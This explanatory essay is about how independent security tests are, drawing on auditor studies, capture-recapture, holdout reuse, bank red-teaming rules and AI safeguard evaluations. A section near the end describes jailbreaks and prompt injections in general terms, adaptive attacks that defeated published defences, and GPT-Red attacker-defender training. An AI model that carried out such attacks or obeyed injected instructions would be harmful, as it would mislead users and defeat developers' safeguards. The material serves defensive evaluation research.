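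To get the missing measurement, a bank needs another test in which it withholds the information. It can do part of this within a combined exercise. The testers could prepare 20 attacks, give the analysts advance details of ten chosen at random, and run the other ten without warning during the same week. If the analysts noticed nine of the announced attacks and four of the others, the advance details would seem to have raised their score by about 50 percentage points, though with so few attacks the estimate would be rough. The score of four out of ten would still be somewhat too high, because the analysts would know that a test was under way, an advantage that only a covert test would remove.

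Any report of a result also has to include what the defenders were told. During Millennium Challenge, the blue commander praised a planned raid as evidence that a new intelligence database worked. Van Riper reports that the controllers had given the information directly to the blue team's staff, and that the organisers linked the raid to the database only afterwards. A summary could mislead a bank's directors in the same way, without anyone lying, if it gave the 70 per cent detection rate but left out the warning.

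## Do testers who depend on the people they test report less?

Joint work can change what honest testers report. Suppose the security firm has spent a week working beside the bank's analysts and hopes the bank will hire it again next year. Its testers have got to know the analysts and have heard good reasons for most of the bank's security trade-offs. They also helped write several new detection rules, and the bank now asks them whether its detection is good enough. Their report may be milder than an outsider's, even if every statement in it is true.

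Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so accountants have names for these pressures. Under the international code of the accounting ethics board IESBA (2025), the hope of being hired again is a self-interest threat, a financial or other interest that may improperly influence an accountant's judgement. A familiarity threat is the danger that a long or close relationship will make the accountant too sympathetic to the client's interests or too ready to accept its work. A self-review threat is the danger that an accountant "will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgment" or activity when relying on it for current work. This includes earlier work by a colleague at the same firm, so by this definition the bank does not solve the problem by asking another tester from the same firm to judge the new rules.

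### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on self-interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each factory hires its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules allowed the regulator to strike off auditors for inaccurate reports and barred any audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

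In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They changed the audit system at 233 randomly chosen plants and left the old one in place at the other 240. They assigned each of the 233 an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings agreed best with the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

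Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent were in a range just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported compliance for 29 per cent of readings across all pollutants. The new system cut that share by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still recorded a suspicious number of readings just below the limit.

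Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. The fall came mostly from water pollutants and from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved them for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1 per cent of readings.

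### Which of the changes worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. It does rule out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest auditors, because 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the second year and reported more pollution when the plant was not paying them.

The evidence for accuracy pay is fairly good but not experimental. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Reported pollution at the other plants did not jump. Another change at the start of that year could in principle explain the jump.

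The evidence that the repeat checks improved reporting is weaker. At plants under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently received a repeat visit. Duflo and colleagues think these firms had realised that someone might check their work there too.

The Gujarat study has no separate estimates for random assignment, central payment and the higher fee. Duflo and colleagues argue that these parts depend on each other. Without checks on the readings, a plant can secretly top up the auditor's flat fee in return for a good report. Even with checks, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants still choose them. The argument is convincing, but it means a banking supervisor who copied only the central payment could not cite Gujarat as evidence that it would work.

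The auditors in Gujarat also made up readings, which is far worse than the honest but overly mild reporting that a bank might worry about. A study of auditors in less corrupt conditions is a better guide to these smaller distortions.

### Repeat visits, training and payment in factory audits

Many international brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories obey rules on matters like child labour, working hours and fire safety. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large company carried out at 5,819 factories between 2004 and 2009. In each audit, they counted only the types of violation that auditors interpret the same way everywhere. They classed an audit as a repeat visit if anyone on the team had audited that factory earlier in the period. They measured a team's training by the number of the company's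 courses that its most trained member had completed.

The researchers compared each factory with itself over time, so that a permanently bad factory would not distort the result. They also accounted for how many audits each factory had already had, since factories tend to fix problems after each one. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded |
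|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4 per cent fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8 per cent fewer |
| The most trained member had taken one more course | 2 per cent more |
| The team included both men and women, instead of only men | 7 per cent more |

Payment and familiarity have real but small effects, well under one violation per audit. Seven extra training courses were associated with about one more recorded violation, so training could offset these effects. Longer service at the auditing company also raised the count, though each additional year added less.

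Nobody assigned the auditors or the payers at random. The company chose its teams mainly by language and availability, and the brands nearly always decided who paid, which makes it less likely that bad factories arranged to get lenient auditors. But Short and colleagues had no independent measure of the factories' true condition, so they could not show directly that the returning auditors had missed anything. George Ball, who studies medical device inspections at Indiana University, objects in Today's Medical Developments that a lower violation count may simply mean that conditions have improved.

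### Does familiarity help testers find more?

The usual defence of a returning team is that it already knows the system. It doesn't spend its first week learning where everything is, and it may remember an old server that the bank's diagram leaves out. Several managers of auditing companies told Short and colleagues that sending the same people back could make an audit quicker and cheaper. Duflo and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that a complex client, whose books take time to learn, may need to keep the same auditor for more than a year.

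In the factory audits, auditors who had worked longer for the company recorded more violations, but those who knew the particular factory recorded fewer. This suggests that a bank could benefit from experience by hiring a veteran tester who has never seen its network.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) tested whether inspectors' familiarity with a plant affects how well their inspections predict product recalls, which inspectors do not control. It compared 4,767 inspections of medical device plants by the FDA, the US regulator, with 2,863 later device recalls, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma, in *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), that an inspector's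 first visit to a plant predicted its recalls well, but repeat visits by the same inspector predicted them much less well. If familiarity helped inspectors to see more, their reports should have become better at predicting recalls with each visit.

The risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits by the same inspector, whatever the inspector reported. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* puts the increase at 57 per cent after an inspector's third visit. That figure relies on a small part of the data. The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists only 285 inspections that were an inspector's third or later visit to a plant. The FDA may send the same inspector back to plants that worry it, which would raise the recall rate even if inspectors had not become complacent. This explains the loss of predictive power less well.

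These results matter for combined exercises because familiarity seems to have weakened the inspections even though plants do not hire their FDA inspectors, who therefore had no repeat business to hope for. Shah, quoted in *A fresh set of eyes* (Medical Xpress, 2017), connects the problem to the FDA's decade of trying to build a more collaborative relationship with manufacturers.

Knowing the system may still help more in security testing than in factory inspection. A factory auditor checks a fixed list of yes-or-no items, such as whether an emergency exit is blocked, and a newcomer can check most of them on the first day, but a tester looking for a route into the payment system has to work out what to check. None of these studies measured that kind of search, so they give a bank good reason to change its testers occasionally, but not to do so every year.

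### Why red teams differ from auditors

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who gained customers by finding nothing, red teams often gain them by breaking in, because a story about reaching the payment system is good advertising. A head of security who wants a larger budget may also welcome a long list of weaknesses. But if the bank needs a clean report to show to a supervisor or a large customer, the red team's incentive resembles that of the auditors in Gujarat. An AI developer that pays an outside evaluator could want either a long list of weaknesses or a clean report.

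Even a red team that wants to impress may under-report. Testers who want a reputation for dramatic break-ins have an incentive to report the one route that reached the payment system, but little incentive to write up 20 dull misconfigurations that would embarrass the analysts who helped them all week.

Once testers have reported a weakness, their dependence on the bank matters little, because anyone can replay the attack. Testers have more room to be generous when they judge how well the defenders did. If an analyst opened an alert and then closed it as harmless, the tester has to decide whether that counts as noticing the attack, and a friendly tester may say yes. Dependence can most easily distort the claim that few weaknesses remain, since testers can support it by searching less hard or by not reporting what they find.

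A red team's decision to withhold a weakness is harder to detect than a false pollution reading. A second auditor can check the reading by measuring the chimney's emissions again. But if a second red team finds a weakness that the first did not report, the first may have left it out, searched carelessly or been unlucky.

### Repeat checks on testers

Gujarat's repeat checks could nevertheless work for security tests if the bank looked at many results instead of one. A second firm could re-examine a random fifth of the systems the first had reported as sound, but it would have to do so without warning the first firm and before the bank changed anything. In Gujarat, the colleges that made the repeat visits could not compete for the audits they were checking. A rival security firm, by contrast, would have a motive to exaggerate what the first had missed, although having to demonstrate each weakness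 would limit how much it could exaggerate.

The control team could also plant weaknesses and count how many the testers report. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which the client changes something at random and watches whether the monitor reports it. Suppose the bank plants ten weaknesses and a diligent team has an independent 70 per cent chance of finding each. The team should report about seven, and would report three or fewer only about 1 per cent of the time. The bank could not tell from a score of three whether the testers were lenient or incompetent, but either would be a reason to hire someone else.

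The planted weaknesses would have to be harmless decoys or sit on a copy of the network, so that they did not help a real intruder. The bank could also plant only weaknesses it could imagine, so a high score would be weak evidence about any others.

The people who check auditors' work can lose their independence too. Duflo and colleagues warn that those making repeat visits might eventually collude with the auditors. Rotating auditors does not replace checking their work, since Gujarat's three-year limit on audit firms had not prevented widespread false reporting.

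Self-review needs a different remedy, because none of these studies measured it and a tester may honestly miss a fault. Replaying the attack shows, with little room for opinion, whether a new detection rule raises an alert. The bias is more likely to affect the choice of what to replay, since a tester who helped write the rule may try only the variations they have already thought of. Y-12's guard contractor had a more obvious conflict, since it helped plan tests of its own guards.

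IESBA tells accountants to remove the circumstances that create a threat, add safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or give up the work. The bank could remove the threat by having its testers point out gaps and leave the repairs to the analysts, but it would lose some of the speed that made joint work attractive. It would lose less of that speed if the testers helped with the repairs and the bank gave the retest to another firm that could choose its own variations of the attack.

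## How does sharing findings change what later tests can show?

A second security firm can check the first firm's work only if the bank is careful about what it passes on. If the second firm reads the first firm's report before testing, it will tend to find the same weaknesses. If the bank's engineers read the report, they will repair what it lists, and a repeat of the same test will then give a good score even if the rest of the system has not improved. Both kinds of sharing make it harder to judge how many weaknesses remain, though they don't cast doubt on those already demonstrated.

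### Estimating what two teams missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that software engineers adopted this method, called capture–recapture, in 1992 to estimate how many faults a review had missed.

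Suppose the bank's network has *N* weaknesses. One firm finds *n*₁ of them, a second firm finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists. If the first firm's search has no bearing on what the second firm finds, the second firm should find about the same share of the first firm's list as it finds of all the weaknesses in the network:

*m* / *n*₁ = *n*₂ / *N*, and therefore *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

*A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* applies this formula, which biologists call the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, to software inspections. If the firms find 30 and 20 weaknesses with 12 in common, the second firm has found 40 per cent of the first firm's list. Its 20 are therefore probably about 40 per cent of all the weaknesses, which makes the total about 50. The two lists contain 38 different weaknesses, so about 12 remain unseen.

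The estimate changes a great deal if the firms share information, even if each still finds the same number:

| How the firms worked | Weaknesses on both lists | Different weaknesses found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 12 | 38 | 50 | 12 |
| The second firm read the first firm's report | 18 | 32 | 33 | 1 |
| The firms divided the network between them | 3 | 47 | 200 | 153 |

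If the network has 50 weaknesses, the briefed search leaves 18 undiscovered, although the formula predicts almost none. The divided search leaves only three, although the formula predicts 153. Of the three arrangements, dividing the network finds the most weaknesses but gives the least accurate estimate of how many are left. A bank that only wants to make repairs should probably divide the network and ignore the estimate.

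The estimate is rough even when the firms work separately, because chance alone could easily change the number of matches by two. With 10 matches instead of 12, the estimate would be 60, and with 14 it would be 43.

The formula also assumes that the network stays the same between the two searches. In a combined exercise the analysts repair weaknesses as the testers find them, so the second firm can't find those weaknesses again. This shrinks the overlap and raises the estimate. The bank can correct for this if it keeps good records. If it repaired ten of the first firm's 30 weaknesses before the second search, it can leave those ten out and compare the second list with the remaining 20. The firms also have to describe their findings in enough detail for someone to match them, since one faulty setting on 40 machines could count as one weakness or as 40.

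The assumption most likely to fail is that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. Suppose the network has 100 weaknesses, and each firm has a 70 per cent chance of finding each of the 40 easy ones but only a 5 per cent chance of finding each of the 60 hard ones. Each firm will find about 31, with about 20 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 48, which would leave six still to be found, but 58 actually remain. The estimate is too low because both firms found mostly easy weaknesses, so their findings overlap heavily even though they shared nothing.

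Studies of software reviews suggest that such underestimates are common. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute them to assumptions that software development does not fully meet, and report that a correction based on past experience improved the estimates. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several versions of the method on data from real inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough, and all the evidence of error pointed to substantial underestimation.

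A bank that hires two firms has only two searches to compare, though each firm may employ several testers. Reviewing a document also differs from attacking a network, so the threshold of four may not apply to network tests. The bank would still be wise to treat an estimate of 12 unseen weaknesses as a rough minimum, if the firms did not divide up the network and nobody repaired it between the searches.

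### Separate teams with the same blind spot

Keeping two firms apart prevents them from copying each other, but they may still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested how often this happens among programmers. They studied a safety technique that runs several separately written programs in parallel and uses the majority's answer. The technique works best if the programs fail on different inputs.

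Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 that the published statistics imply for independent failures. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The shared failures involved programs by students from both universities, so they cannot all be due to one teacher or one set of friends.

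Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form at one of the points, which will be either 180 degrees or zero if they do. More than one programmer forgot the zero case. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and the student with the most experience of this kind of software made several mistakes that others made too.

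People may go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Another possibility is that ordinary testing catches individual slips but leaves shared misunderstandings behind. If the second explanation also holds for security, the weaknesses left in a bank's network after several rounds of testing would be the ones its testers tend to overlook. Another test by similar people would then find few problems and could falsely reassure the bank.

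The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had less than a year of work experience. They were also writing programs, not looking for weaknesses in them. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for other programs. Supporters of the technique criticised the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment does show that working separately does not guarantee statistical independence, which is all the argument here requires.

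A bank can measure how dependent two teams are only up to a point. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. Security testers miss weaknesses much more often than such software fails, so their shared misses are easier to count. A bank can count them by planting weaknesses, which can also expose a lenient tester. If it planted 100 and each firm missed 30, independent firms would have about nine misses in common. If they had 20 in common, the bank would know that the second firm added less than it seemed to.

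The question is practical again because language models have made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with many versions of the same program. Several copies of one model probably share more misunderstandings than 27 students do, and a red team of such copies would have the same problem.

### When engineers repair the system to fit the test

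Once the bank's engineers have seen the findings, their repairs may block the 30 attacks in the report without fixing the underlying flaws, just as a detection rule may catch only the attack the analysts wrote it for. Passing a retest with the same 30 attacks is therefore weak evidence that the flaws are gone.

People who build machine-learning systems guard against this by building the system with one part of their data and keeping the rest as a held-out test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the held-out score is a valid estimate of performance because the system is independent of the test data. The system may stop being independent once the developers change it in response to the score and use the same test again.

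A developer can get a better score this way even with a system that has learned nothing. Suppose a test contains 10,000 messages, half of them attacks, and a developer writes 100 filters that guess at random. If she submits all 100 and keeps the best, it will score about 51 per cent by luck. She can also use the scores to build a combined filter, by reversing the answers of every filter that scored below 50 per cent and then letting all 100 vote on each message. The combined filter will score about 53 per cent on this test and 50 per cent on new messages.

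Test scores can become less accurate when developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. If *n* is the number of test items and *k* the number of systems that developers try on them, the error in the best score grows roughly like √(log *k* / *n*) when they choose all the systems in advance. When each system can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow like √(*k* / *n*). For 100 systems and 10,000 items, ignoring constants, the error is about 0.02 if the systems are chosen in advance and can reach 0.10 if they are not. In the worst case, 100 rounds of adjustment make a 10,000-item test about as informative as a 460-item test of systems chosen in advance.

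Dwork and colleagues propose limiting what the developers learn from a test. Their method compares a system's score on the data used to build it with its score on held-out data. If the two scores are close, the developers learn only that. Otherwise, they receive the held-out score with random noise added. This lets them use the same test many more times.

The reasoning behind a related method is easier to apply to security. Five answers of "pass" or "fail" have only 32 possible sequences, so they can lead the engineers to at most 32 versions of the next system. If any one version, fixed in advance, has a small chance of scoring much too well by luck, the chance that the final version does so is at most 32 times as large. A full report on every attack can lead to far more versions, so it offers no such protection. But the bank's engineers need the full report to make repairs, because a bare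 "fail" doesn't tell them what to fix.

The usual solution is to use different material for the repair and the retest. Google DeepMind, for example, withholds some of its safety tests from the people who develop its models, and the US military follows cooperative tests with adversarial ones. The new material only has to stay secret until someone uses it, but preparing it costs money every time.

### Why image benchmarks held up

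Several studies suggest that the worst case is rare in practice. For years, researchers tuned image-recognition systems on the same public test sets, which gave them many chances to fit the tests. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) examined whether they had, using new test sets for two well-known image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, that were built by following the original procedure as closely as possible.

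The systems scored lower on the new images but ranked in almost the same order. Each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new test. If the later systems had mostly learned the quirks of the old test, each point would have corresponded to less than one. An earlier retest, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), reached the same conclusion about tuning. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions, in which entrants could repeatedly check their progress against a public ranking, but a separate test, used only once, decided the winner. It found little evidence that entrants had substantially fitted their systems to the public test.

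*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reviews possible reasons and argues that systems that make similar predictions use up a test more slowly than unrelated ones. Other researchers have pointed out that developers often check only whether they have beaten the previous best score, which tells them less than a full set of results would. The developer with 100 random filters, by contrast, was trying to exploit the test.

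These results weaken the claim that repeated testing always ruins a test, but they are less reassuring for security. The new photographs came from the same kind of source as the old ones, and nobody had chosen them to fool a particular system, whereas attackers choose their inputs to do that. A bank whose filter has not overfitted to last year's false invoices will still lose money if this year's criminals write theirs to get past it. A score on fixed attacks can therefore mislead because the engineers fitted the system to the test or because attackers have since changed their methods.

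### AI safeguards under fresh attack

Developers have often used fixed attacks to test AI safeguards against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden help from a model, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Many researchers score their defences on a published list of attacks that worked against older models.

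Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 such defences. The researchers came from several universities and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack that seemed most likely to succeed and used a program that proposed an attack, adapted it to the defence's response and tried again. They kept to the original papers' test tasks where they could, gave the attackers plenty of computing power, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

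The reported attack success rate for most of the defences was originally near zero. Under the new attacks, it was above 90 per cent for most of them. For one defence that trained the model to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent. It rose from as little as 1 per cent to more than 95 per cent for two others, one that marked trusted text with special symbols and one that repeated the user's request. The most resistant of the filters that screen for injections still let through 71 per cent of attacks.

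Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. If the automated search had been the only test, a reader could have concluded that almost a third of those cases were safe.

The successful new attacks demonstrate weaknesses, whatever the researchers' motives. It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from fitting the defence to the test, because the attacks were new and, at the same time, the attackers were more powerful and could see how the defence reacted. The figures also don't predict how often everyday attacks would succeed. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and they accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

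For one defence, the effect of attackers' knowledge was measured separately. Attackers who knew nothing about how it worked succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and those who knew its full design succeeded 95 per cent. Their knowledge made the test harder for the defence, whereas a test becomes easier when defenders know it.

Several studies from 2026, of varying quality, suggest that a fixed test can overstate how well a defence works. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low attack rates on a fixed test had rates of up to 50 per cent under adaptive attack. But it used 420 cases for the fixed test and 40 for the adaptive attacks, and those 40 were chosen because they were vulnerable, so the true gap is probably smaller. *PIArena* (2026) is more useful for judging whether defences are fitted to particular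 tests, because it also compared fixed tests with one another. Defences that did well on one often did badly on others, a difference that cannot be due to stronger attackers.

A low attack success rate on a fixed test may not be due to the defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the standard fixed attack succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time against the model Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked highly effective. *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attacks had some success against most of the defences that stopped the fixed attack. In a few cases they did worse than the fixed attack, mainly against defences that were already weak.

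Some defences have survived adaptive tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defences meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. One that used ordinary code to check the model's answers before they reached the user leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A secret is easy for a program to recognise, so this approach may not work for harms that are harder to define.

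*AutoDojo* also identifies two defences that track where information comes from, so rewording an attack doesn't get past them if their rules are correct. Defences like these, which put controls outside the model, may be stronger, but *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that researchers still test them mostly on fixed attacks. Some designers have attacked their own systems, but there is no standard, independent adaptive test for all of these defences.

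Adaptive attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way to train models against injected instructions, reports trying a published attack program on its own models and some others. In most cases the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of safety, and claims only that its method resists fixed attacks.

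### Attackers and defenders that train together

If defences fail because they were trained on old attacks, developers could train the defender against an attacker that keeps improving. This is the closest that AI training comes to a combined exercise, because each side practises against the other as both improve. It also raises the question of who should test the defender, since it has adapted to one attacker during training.

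OpenAI has done this on the largest scale so far. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that was rewarded for each valid prompt injection, and defending models that were rewarded for resisting the injections and finishing their original tasks. An attacker that faced a single defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers had it face many different defenders. They then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, one of OpenAI's main models.

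To keep test material out of training, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole groups of tasks, including all programming tasks. On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted about 50 to 89 per cent of attacks and did better than earlier OpenAI models. Because the held-out attacks were harder than the training attacks, these scores probably understate how well it resists GPT-Red's typical attacks.

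But GPT-Red had written those attacks too. Two further tests used outside material from a public contest in late 2025, in which people tried to inject instructions into AI models. In one, OpenAI recreated the contest's tasks and had GPT-Red attack them, and fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded. In the other, OpenAI replayed the attacks people had written for the contest. After a person corrected one grading mistake, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted all of them.

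Neither test shows how GPT-5.6 would fare against a new attacker who adapts to it. The first used an adaptive attacker, but the model had trained on that attacker's methods. The second used attackers who were new to the model, but they had written their attacks for older models and did not adapt them to this one. The defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had also looked strong on this type of test. OpenAI ran every test itself, so the results also lack organisational independence.

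The first test is still worth taking seriously, because a defender that resists GPT-Red has resisted a capable attacker. When GPT-Red attacked an older model on the contest's tasks, it succeeded more often than the human contestants had. Wallace and colleagues concede that people might still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not tried.

A smaller academic study did use outside attackers. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both attacker and defender. It rewrote requests to get past the safeguards, then answered them as the defender, and a separate model judged the answers.

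Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the method. Suppose the two roles reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy. The defender can always refuse to answer, which is assumed to score zero. If some request led it to an unsafe answer with a score below zero, the attacker would make that request, and the defender would do better to refuse. So no such request exists at equilibrium. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because training may never reach equilibrium, as they acknowledge, and "safe" means only that the judging model rates an answer as safe, so any blind spot in the judge affects both roles.

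The joint training modestly improved resistance to attack. Liu and colleagues tested three sizes of one model, before and after the training, with three adaptive attack programs written by other researchers. The most successful program, which attacks over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 76 to 88 per cent of tasks before the training and 62 to 80 per cent afterwards. The success rates of a second program fell by 39 to 51 per cent, to between 11 and 19 per cent of tasks. The models that judged these attacks were different from the one used as a judge in training, so the gains are not just a result of learning to satisfy that judge.

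Liu and colleagues also trained a defender on fixed attacks. It soon looked almost perfect in training, but the jointly trained defender did better on most outside tests. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, disguised requests got past the largest original model 13 per cent of the time, the version trained on fixed attacks 8 per cent, and the jointly trained version 6 per cent. On another collection the two trained versions were about equal. The widest gap between them, 51 per cent against 37, was on a collection that had also supplied the starting prompts for training.

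Joint training seems to produce better defenders than training on a fixed list of attacks, though how much better depends heavily on who tests them. For GPT-5.6, the most informative check would be a new contest in which people who had not worked with GPT-Red attacked the model directly and could adapt to its responses. OpenAI could then train the model on their successful attacks, but it would need different attackers for the next test.

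## How do bank regulators and the US military use both kinds of test?

European Union financial regulators and the US Department of Defense both test a system twice, once as an enemy would attack it and once with the defenders' help, but in opposite orders. In the EU, testers first attack a bank covertly and normally work with its analysts only after the attack is over. The Pentagon's testers first examine a system with the people responsible for it and later attack it as an enemy would. The order affects what each test can measure, because defenders go into the second test knowing what they learned in the first.

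### The European sequence

TIBER-EU began as a framework that national authorities could choose to adopt. EU law now requires the same kind of test at banks, insurers, exchanges and other financial firms that the authorities select. The European Commission copied the framework's method into its 2025 regulation, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) gives three years as the usual interval between tests.

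| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The bank forms a control team and proposes which of its critical functions to test | Six months from the authority's notice |
| Threat intelligence | An outside firm studies who might attack the bank and how | About four weeks |
| Covert attack | The testers attack the bank's live systems | At least 12 weeks |
| Red team report | The testers describe what they tried and what worked | Within four weeks of the attack's end |
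| Blue team report | The analysts set out what they detected | Within ten weeks of the attack's end |
| Replay and combined exercise | Both teams go through the attack, then explore what it left out | Within the same ten weeks |
| Summary and remediation plan | The bank reports the findings and says how it will repair them | Eight weeks after the authority has checked both teams' reports |

The Commission tells banks to keep the control team as small as possible and to give each test a codename, so that the analysts are not more alert than usual. Banks may tell other employees about the test only if they have a compelling reason and the authority's test managers agree.

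When the attack ends, the control team tells the analysts about it and gives them the testers' report. The analysts then write their own report, which must list the attack steps they detected and the matching log entries. This is a useful safeguard, since analysts who already have the full story could easily persuade themselves that they had noticed more than they did. But a log entry proves only that a machine recorded an event, so someone still has to judge whether an analyst understood it at the time.

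The replay follows the attack as it happened. The combined exercise afterwards is compulsory, and the analysts and testers choose its topics together. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) suggests several forms. The teams might rerun a step that left no trace in the logs, try the same attack on a different kind of machine, or discuss how the bank would restore its business after a ransomware attack. They can also try steps that were too risky to take in secret, because the analysts are now there to limit the damage. If the covert team reached the payment system by one route, the teams can now test the others.

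By then the bank already has its measurement of how the defenders behaved during the previous 12 weeks. The exercise cannot change that measurement if the testers have kept a full record.

If the testers find a critical vulnerability during a secret test, the ECB allows the bank's control team to start repairs at once rather than wait for the reports, in consultation with the test manager and with as little effect on the test as possible. The delay that combined exercises remove therefore mostly affects less urgent weaknesses.

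### Who controls the test?

The bank chooses and hires its testers, so the test lacks full organisational independence, as did the old audit system in Gujarat. But the authority approves the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan, and it can stop the bank from hiring a firm that doesn't meet the regulation's requirements. The testers report at least weekly to both the control team and the authority's test managers. A test manager can refuse to recognise a test if someone has cheated or if its secrecy or quality has suffered.

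The bank also keeps some influence over the attack. The head of its control team picks at least three of the scenarios the intelligence firm proposes, after hearing from the testers and the test managers. The intelligence firm must come from outside the bank even if the testers work for the bank, so the bank's staff are not the only source of ideas.

The ECB notes that the largest banks, those classed as significant, may not use their own employees as testers. Other firms may do so if the authority approves, though the ECB says this should be exceptional, and they must hire external testers for every third test. A team that mixes insiders and outsiders counts as internal. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the firm or its group's IT provider for the past year.

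The ECB prefers external testers, partly because they may have more resources and more up-to-date skills, and because a test by insiders may be less transparent. Insiders also know what the bank can detect, and they may have grown used to its systems and people. This could distort results in opposite ways. Insiders can use what they know to avoid detection, which makes the bank's analysts look worse than they would against outsiders. They may also overlook a route that an outsider would try, which makes the network look safer than it is. The ECB recommends adding at least one experienced external test manager to an internal team. That manager can suggest routes the insiders would overlook, but the insiders would still know what the bank can detect.

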